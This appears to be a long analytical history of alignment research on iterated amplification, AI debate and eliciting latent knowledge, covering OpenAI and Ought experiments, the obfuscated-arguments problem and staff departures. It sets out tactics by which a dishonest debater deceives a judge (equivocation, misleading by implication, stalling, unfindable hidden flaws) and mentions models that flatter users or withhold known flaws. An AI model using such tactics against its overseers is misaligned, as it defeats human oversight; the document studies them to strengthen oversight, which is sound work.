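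Other people's ideas appear at nearly every stage. The contest post listed as one obstacle that amplification might run into the problems that interested MIRI. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano thanked Irving, who used the name "belief closure" for a similar property at OpenAI. He also noted there that limiting a person to small inputs would remove know-how they can use only on large ones, which is very close to Dai's objection about translation. *nuances with ascription universality*, a discussion of his definition, draws partly on points that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI made at a workshop.

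The clearest acknowledgement is in an appendix to the ELK report, where Christiano and colleagues wrote that readers who found the problem important should give "significant epistemic credit" to researchers at MIRI, who had been interested in it much earlier. They said Yudkowsky's essay "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" discussed essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator. They also related their method to one Yudkowsky had described in 2015, though they were more willing to use unlikely counterexamples and didn't claim the method was necessary.

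Christiano did not necessarily get the central idea from Yudkowsky. In 2015, before iterated amplification, he had written about two kinds of system for labelling videos. One predicts what label a person would give, and the other learns how descriptions correspond to what is in the video. He pointed out that the first kind could go badly wrong if a video showed a message offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple. The contrast between these systems is much the same as the one between the human simulator and the direct translator.

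We probably can't say who first identified the general problem of ontology identification, but it is easier to say who worked out that it was a problem for amplification. MIRI's researchers had mostly discussed it as a difficulty in specifying an AI's goals, especially when the AI's picture of the world changes or its actions lead to unfamiliar situations. It wasn't among the main objections in Yudkowsky's critique of amplification. Christiano, with help from Irving and others, connected it to informed oversight, then argued that people couldn't solve it just by adding more assistants or longer debates.

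That argument redirected his research, and it was largely his own. But MIRI had helped shape his idea of what a hard problem looked like, probably well before 2018, and that kind of influence from a critic wouldn't show up as a reply to any particular objection.

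## What did the program's own experiments find?

Christiano reached most of his doubts by argument. But OpenAI and Ought also tested parts of amplification and debate between 2018 and 2020, and several tests went badly. If the results redirected the program, they should have come before the change, and the researchers should have learned something from them that they didn't already believe.

### Amplification with the hard part filled in

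The earliest experiments went well. In the 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five puzzles from computer science, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. Another puzzle concerned repeated shuffles. A shuffle σ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to say where an item x ends up after dozens of repetitions. This question is easy to split. For example,

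σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

To find where an item is after 13 shuffles, one can ask where it is after six, ask where six more would move it from there, and look up where the last shuffle puts it. A model that can already handle six shuffles can therefore help produce training examples for 13.

A short program, rather than a person, split the questions into subquestions. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This supports the claim that learning to split a problem can take much less data than learning to solve it. Training also stayed stable, even though one wrong subanswer could spoil a whole answer. Because of this, each team of copies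 of the model was slightly less accurate than the model had been on easier questions.

But the experiments couldn't have failed in the way that worried Christiano, because the computer program always had a way to split the puzzles. He and his co-authors wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

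At the end of 2018, Ought (2018) described Relay, a short exploratory project to see how people would divide up work if they didn't have to use a tree of questions and answers. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on puzzles that combine mathematics and programming, taken from the website Project Euler. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer spent up to ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle before. Ought estimated that a person working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

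The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on the same puzzle and failed, probably in part because of one faulty line of code that nobody had time to find. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

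This is weaker evidence against the decomposition hypothesis than it looks. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one programmer might not have finished the harder puzzles in that time either. Most players tried only a few puzzles and had little chance to build good habits. In a relay, each player also hands the whole problem to the next, whereas in amplification each assistant gets a separate question. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone, and it didn't continue the project. Ben Goldhaber, who led it, later said that it hadn't been particularly informative about the larger question, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

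### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to solve problems in pieces to asking them to check an expert's work in pieces. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

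The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was, given the evidence for it. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. When they took the median estimate and required it to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

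One-level arguments reached 65%, so the experiment didn't show that a second level helped, even though the judges of two-level arguments had a slight advantage because some of them saw more text. The result matters because amplification depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones.

Some of the mistakes resemble the problem Dai raised about translation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", but he was describing immature people in their twenties. The rest of the review made their age fairly clear, but no short quotation did, so someone who had read the whole page would have known the claim was false but couldn't easily have shown it in 200 characters.

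Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step could distinguish some valid ones from invalid ones but was brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps. It expected larger trees and better instructions to help. The test was fairly easy, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited two-level arguments.

### Did these results refute amplification?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the experiments confirmed something obvious. In 2022 he published what he called an uncharitable rant against "problem factorization", meaning plans like amplification and debate that split up cognitive work. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail for the same reasons real ones do, even if everyone in it was trying to help. In his view, good coordinators are scarce and work rarely divides cleanly between people. A participant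 in Relay had told him that people kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have predicted this.

He also gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. He argued that an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a better contract than the two would together, even though people have had centuries and strong financial reasons to close the gap. A commenter who had worked on engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. The commenter expected the project to collapse with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

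Dai was also sceptical of HCH, but he didn't think the comparison with companies proved much. Economists mostly explain why organisations are inefficient by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person need not have conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who were basically on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems because it is hard to work out what caused a success or failure. He also thought the most persuasive messages would spread through a large enough tree whether or not they were true, which was one of the pressures Christiano had been struggling with in 2018.

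Shah replied that he had foreseen Relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard puzzle, he had guessed that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone. He hadn't given up on amplification because he saw large differences between Relay and the real plan. A company has to train each employee, but developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating just once, and every copy of a model would then follow it. After 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the model would also stand in for about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Wentworth accepted the point about training but said that, if the plan depended on it, researchers should give high priority to testing such methods on people. The number of workers didn't persuade him, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

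In another discussion, a commenter suggested that Ought had picked tasks where success would help make the case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that the idea was wrong. That seems right, and it limits what Wentworth can infer from the failures. Results from strangers with ten minutes each and no practice tell us little about how a huge tree of identical assistants would perform. But Christiano had expected good demonstrations of decomposition within a year or two of 2018, and Ought's experiments didn't produce them.

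Wentworth also recalled asking Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the fallback plan was for when Ought's experiment inevitably failed. He said Christiano "basically" answered "back to more foundational research". According to Wentworth, this is what happened, and experimental feedback had corrected a bad idea. The dates make his account doubtful. Relay had ended in November 2018, so the experiment he remembered as still to come was either a different one or already over. Christiano also says his own doubts predated Relay. The anecdote does suggest that Christiano was considering a return to theory at least a year before he left OpenAI.

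### Debates about physics

OpenAI looked for faults in debate more systematically, through trials. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people play the AI debaters. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

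One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one by whatever means worked. The judge, who knew less physics, had to choose between them after at most ten minutes of reading. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. They wanted dishonest debaters to be at a fundamental disadvantage that might still hold for much more capable AI, so a small statistical edge for honesty wouldn't have been enough.

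The early judges were crowd workers, who tended to rush. Smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate weren't reliable either, so the researchers turned to the rules. They also screened the judges they recruited online. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This kept out careless judges and people who didn't need the debate.

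In debates without much structure, dishonest debaters could often evade a question by pretending not to understand it, asking a new one, or repeating their most convincing point, and the judge lost track of what they had left unanswered. The new rules made both debaters state a few short claims and object to each other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, and from there to a disputed part of the argument for it, until the judge had a narrow question to decide, and whoever won that round won the debate.

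This let a debater mislead by implication, making several claims that were all true but together suggested a wrong answer. The opponent then had no false claim to attack. So the researchers added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. An honest debater could choose to continue the debate on that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

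Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Barnes and colleagues illustrated it with prime numbers. The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, but a dishonest debater says there are five, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong because only 7 is left. The debater can use the first meaning when the opponent attacks the count and the second when the opponent attacks the addition. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes meant only the ice and sometimes the ice with the air inside it, and explaining the difference took more space than the honest debater had.

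The answer was a rule called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of their opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was later attacked, so it can't choose a definition to suit the attack. If it always gives the same definition, the honest debater attacks whatever that definition makes false. If its answers vary when it is asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

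Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers designed substitutes. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer, or the debaters could go back and replay the debate from there. Barnes told Filan that she had originally wanted debaters to list in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Chelsea Voss, who knew of a similar device in complexity theory, suggested the saved copy instead.

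Other rules closed smaller loopholes. A dishonest debater could stall by raising the same point repeatedly, so debaters now had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would regain those points by exposing it, but a dishonest one would keep losing them. Another rule discouraged overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If whoever is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored probabilities by how much evidence the outcome gave for one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, which is a loss on average.

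Barnes thought "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which she also described as fiddling around. She and her colleagues reported tactics and remedies, not success rates. The trials are therefore good evidence of how a dishonest person can win an argument about physics, but they don't show how often judges reached the right answer under the final rules.

### A long argument with one hidden flaw

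None of these rules stopped what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know something must be wrong but neither can find it.

Their clearest example uses formal logic. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend F, which is false. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as either side can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Together these prove F, but exactly one of them is false. If A is true, "A implies F" is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the assertion of A is the only mistake, because logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. The honest debater knows that one of the assertions is false but doesn't know whether A is true, and so can only guess which one to challenge.

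The dishonest debater can then defend each half in the same way. To defend A, they choose another coin-flip statement, B, and assert "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". To defend "A implies F", they do the same with a statement C. That makes four claims, and which one is false depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
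| false | B is false | if B implies A, then A |
| true | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| true | C is false | if C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Each case has a probability of one in four. Each further round doubles the number of claims, and still only one is false. At a depth of ten, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims. A debate follows one path down the tree, so an honest debater who guesses at every fork has one chance in 1,024 of ending at the flaw. If the judge instead checks 100 claims at random, they find the flaw about one time in ten (100/1,024). At a depth of 20, there are more than a million claims, and 100 random checks find the flaw about once in 10,000 tries.

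Telling judges to distrust any long argument that an opponent says contains a mistake would also hurt honest debaters, who sometimes need long arguments, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about those. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two people who disagree about whether it has a flaw. Any step the judge picks will probably look fine, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are 1,023 of the 1,024 steps in the dishonest one.

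The honest arguments about physics became long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of its argument tree written. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Judges need such confidence because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If an argument has 60 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

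Sometimes a judge can recognise the trick. RSA-2048 is a large number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with a test that doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can't say which half of this argument is wrong without knowing more about the factors. But they can explain to the judge that finding the factors is extremely hard, while finding a mistake in a short proof isn't, so only the honest argument should be trusted because nobody has found a flaw in it.

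The physics arguments had no such obvious giveaway. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious of a mechanics argument that used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like. An expert who can tell the difference may know it only from having solved many problems, and then can't prove it to a judge in small steps. The early problem in the trials was tricks with words, and the later one was knowledge that people or models gain from a great deal of data. Dai's objection and Christiano's essays had also led to this second problem.

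Amplification has a version of the same problem. A person might split a question into subquestions, including one the model can't answer. The resulting tree of subquestions can look as good as one that leads to the correct answer, and telling them apart may require checking the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in them. Barnes later said that the team had mostly made up examples and "eyeballed them", and hadn't established the problem firmly enough that other people should necessarily believe it. They had plausible examples and a worrying general recipe, but they hadn't measured how often the tactic beats a skilled opponent.

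### What the theory had promised

Obfuscated arguments mattered so much because of what theorists had hoped debate could do. In 2018 Irving and colleagues studied a simplified game in which the judge is a computer program, H, that must run in polynomial time. Its running time therefore grows like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The questions such a program can answer alone make up the class P. If someone gives it a short proof to check, it can settle the questions in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is larger.

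A debate goes further, because the judge can rely on each player to punish the other's mistakes. Alice wins on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

which means that there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), Alice has an answer (x₂), and so on until H decides for her. Every extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of these is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

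Counting primes shows how a short debate can cover so much work. Alice states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers and how many are in each half. If her total is wrong, either at least one of the half counts is also wrong or the two don't add up to her total. Bob names the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that one number is prime.

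Barnes and colleagues' work on cross-examination raised the theoretical limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. This class contains questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. No judge could read a proof that long, and even describing one stage of the reasoning might take more space than the debate allows. Cross-examination works as if the debater had written out the entire proof beforehand, so that an opponent could look up any line and show it to the judge.

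All of this assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the honest debater in the logic example has to know whether A is true. Irving and colleagues had described their theorem as an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. But the team had hoped that a capable model's intuitions would often let it find the flaw in a huge argument directly. After the trials, Barnes and Christiano called this hope "overly optimistic".

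The researchers now thought that, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, people can trust debate only for questions in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof short enough to read in full, and Arthur checks it. MA is much like NP, except that Arthur can make random choices and accepts a small chance of error. Such a debate could be quite simple. Both sides would write out their whole argument, and a model that imitates a human judge would check every step.

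This would still be useful, since a model could check far more steps than a person has time to read. But the whole argument has to be small compared with the computation used in training, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that. For example, a physicist can be 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

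### What the trials changed

The trials came too late to have started the program's change of direction. Christiano dated his doubts to early 2018 and expressed them in his January 2019 essay on universality, before OpenAI's debates about physics.

Barnes and Christiano noted that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, in cases where playing a debate perfectly would take too much computation. They presented only one finding as new, that a dishonest debater can often create such cases in ordinary language and make them hard to tell from honest arguments. Christiano said in 2021 that the problems Barnes had described "should have been obvious in advance".

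Barnes and colleagues had met what they called the "long computation problem" in practice more than half a year before Christiano proposed learning the prior as a repair in July 2020. The report on obfuscated arguments didn't appear until that December, but the writeup of their 2019 work had already described the problem. Barnes had played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it must, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet she couldn't find the flaw in an argument that it would squirt farther from one of them, which was based on Bernoulli's principle relating a fluid's speed to its pressure. The team's experience with the problem may have made the need for a repair seem more urgent.

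The findings fit the program's later change of direction fairly well. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people would need either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes or a way to trust what a model has learned from data. They named learning the prior as an approach to the second. But even a complete solution to obfuscated arguments wouldn't have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which remains when debate and amplification both work.

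In his reply to Shah, Christiano mentioned Barnes's findings only as another reason for doubt. This probably understates what he learned. If he had already been convinced that debaters couldn't handle huge arguments, it would have been odd to spend so much effort on rules that required them to. The trials seem not to have changed his belief that something was missing, but to have lowered his estimate of how far debate could get without it.

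They affected Barnes more clearly. By April 2021 she had stopped working on debate, and she told Filan that the problem made it "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". New rules had fixed most of the earlier faults, but she thought this one needed a completely different approach. Others drew milder conclusions from the same report. Shah found the problem challenging but wasn't sure it would matter in practice, and he thought techniques for making models more robust might help. Irving, who had commented on a draft, kept working on debate. Researchers later designed protocols meant to avoid obfuscated arguments.

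The trials may have affected how Christiano worked more than what he believed. He and Barnes wrote that the next questions were probably better suited to theory or to experiments with machine learning than to more experiments with people. He left OpenAI a month later and soon began working on theory full-time. The trials can't explain why he chose theory over machine learning experiments, since OpenAI was a very good place to run those.

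## Did the departures from OpenAI cause the change?

Many of the people Christiano had worked with left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and he left within about a month. An outsider could reasonably have guessed that these departures broke up the program.

### Who left, and when

Geoffrey Irving was the first to leave OpenAI. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a set of slides dated 24 April, describes four safety teams at the company, including the Reflection team, which worked on amplification and debate. According to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, he led that team and later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. The biography gives no dates, but other records narrow down when he moved. He was one of the main researchers on the debate trials that Barnes and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019, and by autumn 2020 Christiano was managing the team. Irving had reached DeepMind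 by January 2021, when Adam Gleave, a research intern, began working with him there.

The largest group left around the end of 2020. On 29 December OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became the AI company Anthropic. Readers of the discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* compiled nine other names. Jack Clark and Chris Olah had announced their departures on Twitter, and Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann were reported to be leaving. LinkedIn profiles suggested that Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell left between December and February.

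One commenter wondered whether Christiano's team would leave with the departing staff, but none of its seven members at the time joined Anthropic. Four were still at OpenAI well over a year later. Christiano left at the end of January 2021. Barnes was still there in early April, when AXRP introduced her as a current OpenAI researcher, so her departure came too late to have influenced his.

### What the team was working on

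In autumn 2020, before the founders of Anthropic had announced anything, Christiano published a job post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, which gives a rough breakdown of the team's work. GPT-3 was OpenAI's new language model, which customers could pay to use.

About 20% of the work applied basic alignment methods to that service, so that the model would try to help its users rather than predict the next word of internet text. Another 60% went into tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided. The team was training models to summarize texts longer than its human trainers had time to read, and people supervised these models with help from weaker ones that read shorter passages. This is recognizably amplification, in a setting with real users and about 70 paid workers supplying judgments. The last 20% went into conceptual research and debates between people.

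Amplification had become the team's main engineering project before Christiano left, so it hadn't died out at OpenAI. He had also already written, in an OpenAI job advertisement, that the biggest open problem was whether and how human overseers could use the "knowledge" a model acquires in training. That is close to the problem he published a year later as eliciting latent knowledge.

Departures can end a line of research. Most of OpenAI's interpretability work, which studies what happens inside neural networks, stopped after Olah left, even though several members of his team stayed. The alignment team lost two leaders in little more than a year but continued under a third, Jan Leike.

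### Christiano's reasons for leaving

When Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center on 27 April 2021, he said what he planned to do but not why he had left OpenAI. He had spent the months since January planning, doing some theory, handling logistics and taking time off. "For now it's just me," he wrote. He thought there was a good chance the work would yield big improvements within a few years and that leading AI companies would adopt them.

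Three days later, in Christiano's public question-and-answer session, someone asked why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. Christiano answered that he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical issues. He had generally expected to return to them eventually, and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place to do that, for "a variety of reasons" that he didn't list. He said he would probably have moved earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

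But he also said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when others did. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain by talking to people elsewhere. Their departures had also shaken up the company's safety work, and it felt like a good time to change the management of his team.

In 2023 he gave TIME much the same explanation. He had trained as a theorist and thought theory was his comparative advantage. He had spent four years on experiments largely because so little experimental work on alignment existed, and at OpenAI he could help it get started. He said the exit of Anthropic's founders affected exactly when he left, but wanting to return to theory was "definitely the biggest thing". He also said, as he hadn't in 2021, that he had thought "a little bit" about policy influence. He believed AI companies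 would need outside pressure to behave responsibly, and that some of it should come from people nobody saw as partisans of one company.

The two accounts agree about what mattered most, but their agreement is limited evidence because people tend to repeat an explanation once they have given it. He also had reasons to be tactful. In 2021 he hoped to get the center's ideas into use partly by advising and consulting for AI companies. By 2023 the center was evaluating models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told TIME that his reasonable relationships with people at both companies had made this easier to arrange.

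People familiar with the split have said that some of those who left strongly disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, over safety among other things, which would have given Christiano a reason to be tactful. He was "pretty hesitant" to speak for the others. Some former employees also signed agreements not to disparage the company, so the lack of public complaints from people who left is weak evidence that they had none. Christiano doesn't say in these accounts whether he had signed one.

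His actions after leaving are better evidence of his reasons than his statements. If he had left mainly because his collaborators were leaving, or because of a quarrel over safety, Anthropic would have been the obvious place to go, since it planned to concentrate on research and he already knew many of the people there. Instead he set up a nonprofit where he was the only researcher and worked on theory. He also kept recommending OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment work, which politeness alone didn't require. A disagreement may still have made leaving easier, but it probably wasn't the main reason.

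### Did leaving change what he believed?

Christiano dated his doubts about amplification to early 2018 and published them in his essay on universality two years before he left OpenAI, so the departures can't have caused them.

Irving's 2019 slides show that the same gap was under discussion elsewhere on the team. In one of his examples, a person with long experience predicts rain because it feels like rain, and there may be no chain of small steps for a judge to check. Irving pointed out that ordinary deep learning works this way, and that alignment methods have to be competitive with it. He suggested letting a debater claim that a model trained on a particular set of examples would give a certain answer, and letting the opponent attack any of those examples. But this would take an impractical amount of computing power, and he had no satisfactory way to reduce it.

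He also described a weakness of debate that Barnes's trials ran into later that year. Suppose Alice says there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is good at searching, and a judge may have no way of telling whether he is.

Irving and Christiano both knew about these problems while at OpenAI, and both later changed employers. Only Irving kept working on debate. Their different standards explain that difference better than a change of employer does.

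In 2026 Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier. So he may have persisted with debate partly because he didn't yet see how serious that problem was. If so, his persistence is weaker evidence that someone could fully understand the objections and still think debate was worth pursuing.

In the hiring post, Christiano also quoted Yudkowsky's praise for the team's recent work on learning from human feedback, but a team member added in the comments that Yudkowsky still thought the team was "pretty doomed". The same discussion included the hope that eventually either the team would convince MIRI that AI built with current techniques could be aligned, or MIRI would convince the team that it couldn't. Apparently neither had happened by autumn 2020.

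Leaving may have changed Christiano's beliefs in a smaller way. When asked during the question-and-answer session about his main updates from the past few months, he said that models that "tell me what I want to hear" now seemed to account for a larger share of the long-term problem than he had imagined. The idea wasn't new to him, but he had had more time for theory during those months.

### Time and surroundings

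Leaving OpenAI most clearly changed how Christiano spent his time. If the percentages in the hiring post measure effort, conceptual research and human debates together took the equivalent of 1.4 people on a team of seven. The post doesn't break down Christiano's hours, but he was also managing the team, hiring for it and helping run its experiments. At the center he could work on theory full-time.

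Having uninterrupted time probably mattered as well as having enough of it. Christiano thought that machine learning research involved much more "jumping between things", while theory depended more on following one line of reasoning for a long time and having some clever idea. A manager with several experiments running gets few long stretches to think, so spending a fifth of his week on theory at OpenAI might have produced less than a fifth of what he could do full-time.

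The two places also suited different methods. At OpenAI he had a state-of-the-art model, paying customers, and staff to label data. He told applicants that GPT-3 let the team work on key alignment problems "without relying on conjecture or speculative analogies". The company kept this emphasis after he left, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes "an iterative, empirical approach" in which researchers learn by trying to align very capable systems. He had none of these resources at the new center, so it was natural to invent an algorithm and think of a way it could fail. Within a year he was working on a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond.

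He founded the center in order to do theory, so his preference for theory came before the move. He also did not rule out going back to experiments. In April 2021 he expected to implement and study some of the resulting techniques, perhaps quite soon. He said he might do enough theory on his own to change his mind about how promising it was, and then make his first hires in another area. The center gave him more room for theory and took away the work that had been competing with it.

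Christiano denied that he had returned to theory because he thought the algorithms weren't ready. This is a little hard to accept in full, because he had just called a conceptual question the biggest open problem in his team's work, which must have made theory more attractive. But he had expected to go back to theory anyway, and by 2021 he could leave the applied work to other people. He said he had spent a lot of time at OpenAI largely to get that kind of effort going, so he had less reason to stay once it could continue without him.

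### If he had stayed

In his March 2021 reply to Shah, Christiano wrote that imitative generalization wasn't "the end of the line". He thought that if he had still been doing applied work, they might have had a similar discussion "in a while", when he came up with an algorithm that he thought worked better. Because he was now concentrating on theory, he expected the wait to be much shorter. He assumed he would replace the algorithm whether or not he left, and predicted that leaving would change how soon he did so.

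The dates roughly support his account. At OpenAI, he took about two and a half years to go from deciding that amplification needed something more to publishing a proposal for what to add. After he left, he took about eleven months to find a serious fault in that proposal, settle on a narrower problem and publish a long report about it. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because he was slow to write things up at OpenAI, and for the later report he had two co-authors and had already done much of the groundwork. Still, it's hard to believe he would have finished the report in 2021 while managing a team.

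If he had stayed, he would probably have arrived at something like eliciting latent knowledge a year or more later, since he had already identified the underlying problem. But with GPT-3 at hand, his team would have been tempted to look for cases where a real model had information that its answers left out, and to test ways of extracting it. He might have put less effort into counterexamples that no existing system could produce. Work on amplification would have continued alongside this, as it already was.

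Of the departures, Irving's seems to have affected the timing most, and it delayed the change. If Irving had stayed to run the team, Christiano would probably have gone back to theory sooner, perhaps before anyone had left to found Anthropic.

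## What became of amplification, debate and ELK after 2021?

By the end of 2020, anyone working on amplification and debate could read the report on obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for false conclusions in which neither debater can find the flaw. Many had also heard Christiano's doubts about whether an overseer could know everything a model knows. This evidence was not decisive, since they did not all move on when Christiano did. OpenAI continued with a form of amplification, Irving spent years repairing debate, and Google DeepMind began training models with it.

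### Amplification at OpenAI

In September 2021, eight months after Christiano left, his former team published the results of its summarising project. A model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The trainers only had to compare each summary with the text it was made from. About one book summary in twenty was as good as those written by people who had read the book. Many of the others read like lists of events, as one might expect if no single step takes in much of the story.

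The next year William Saunders, who had won a prize in Christiano's contest for criticism, and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. This setup is half of a debate, because the critic has no opponent. Their measurements also suggested that the models had information about some flaws that they didn't put into words. This is a mild version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and researchers could already study it in these models.

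In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to use AI to help people evaluate AI, but in its best-known paper it instead tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's faulty labels would still learn the right behaviour. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company has since given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

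The public record shows no experiment or argument that ended amplification at OpenAI. The goal of approximating a huge tree of people consulting people had faded before the team broke up, but the practice of using models to help people find mistakes continued.

### A debate the honest side can afford

Irving's later theoretical work focused on the weakness that Barnes's trials had exposed. The 2018 theorem about debate gave both players unlimited computing power, so it couldn't show whether an honest player with limited computing power could win. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest player needs little more computation than doing the task requires, however much the dishonest player uses.

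The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains this result and tries to extend it. Its example is an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI follows a written plan, and some steps need human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws.

1. Alice writes out every step and predicts what a person would say wherever the plan calls for judgment.
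2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person checks that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice does.

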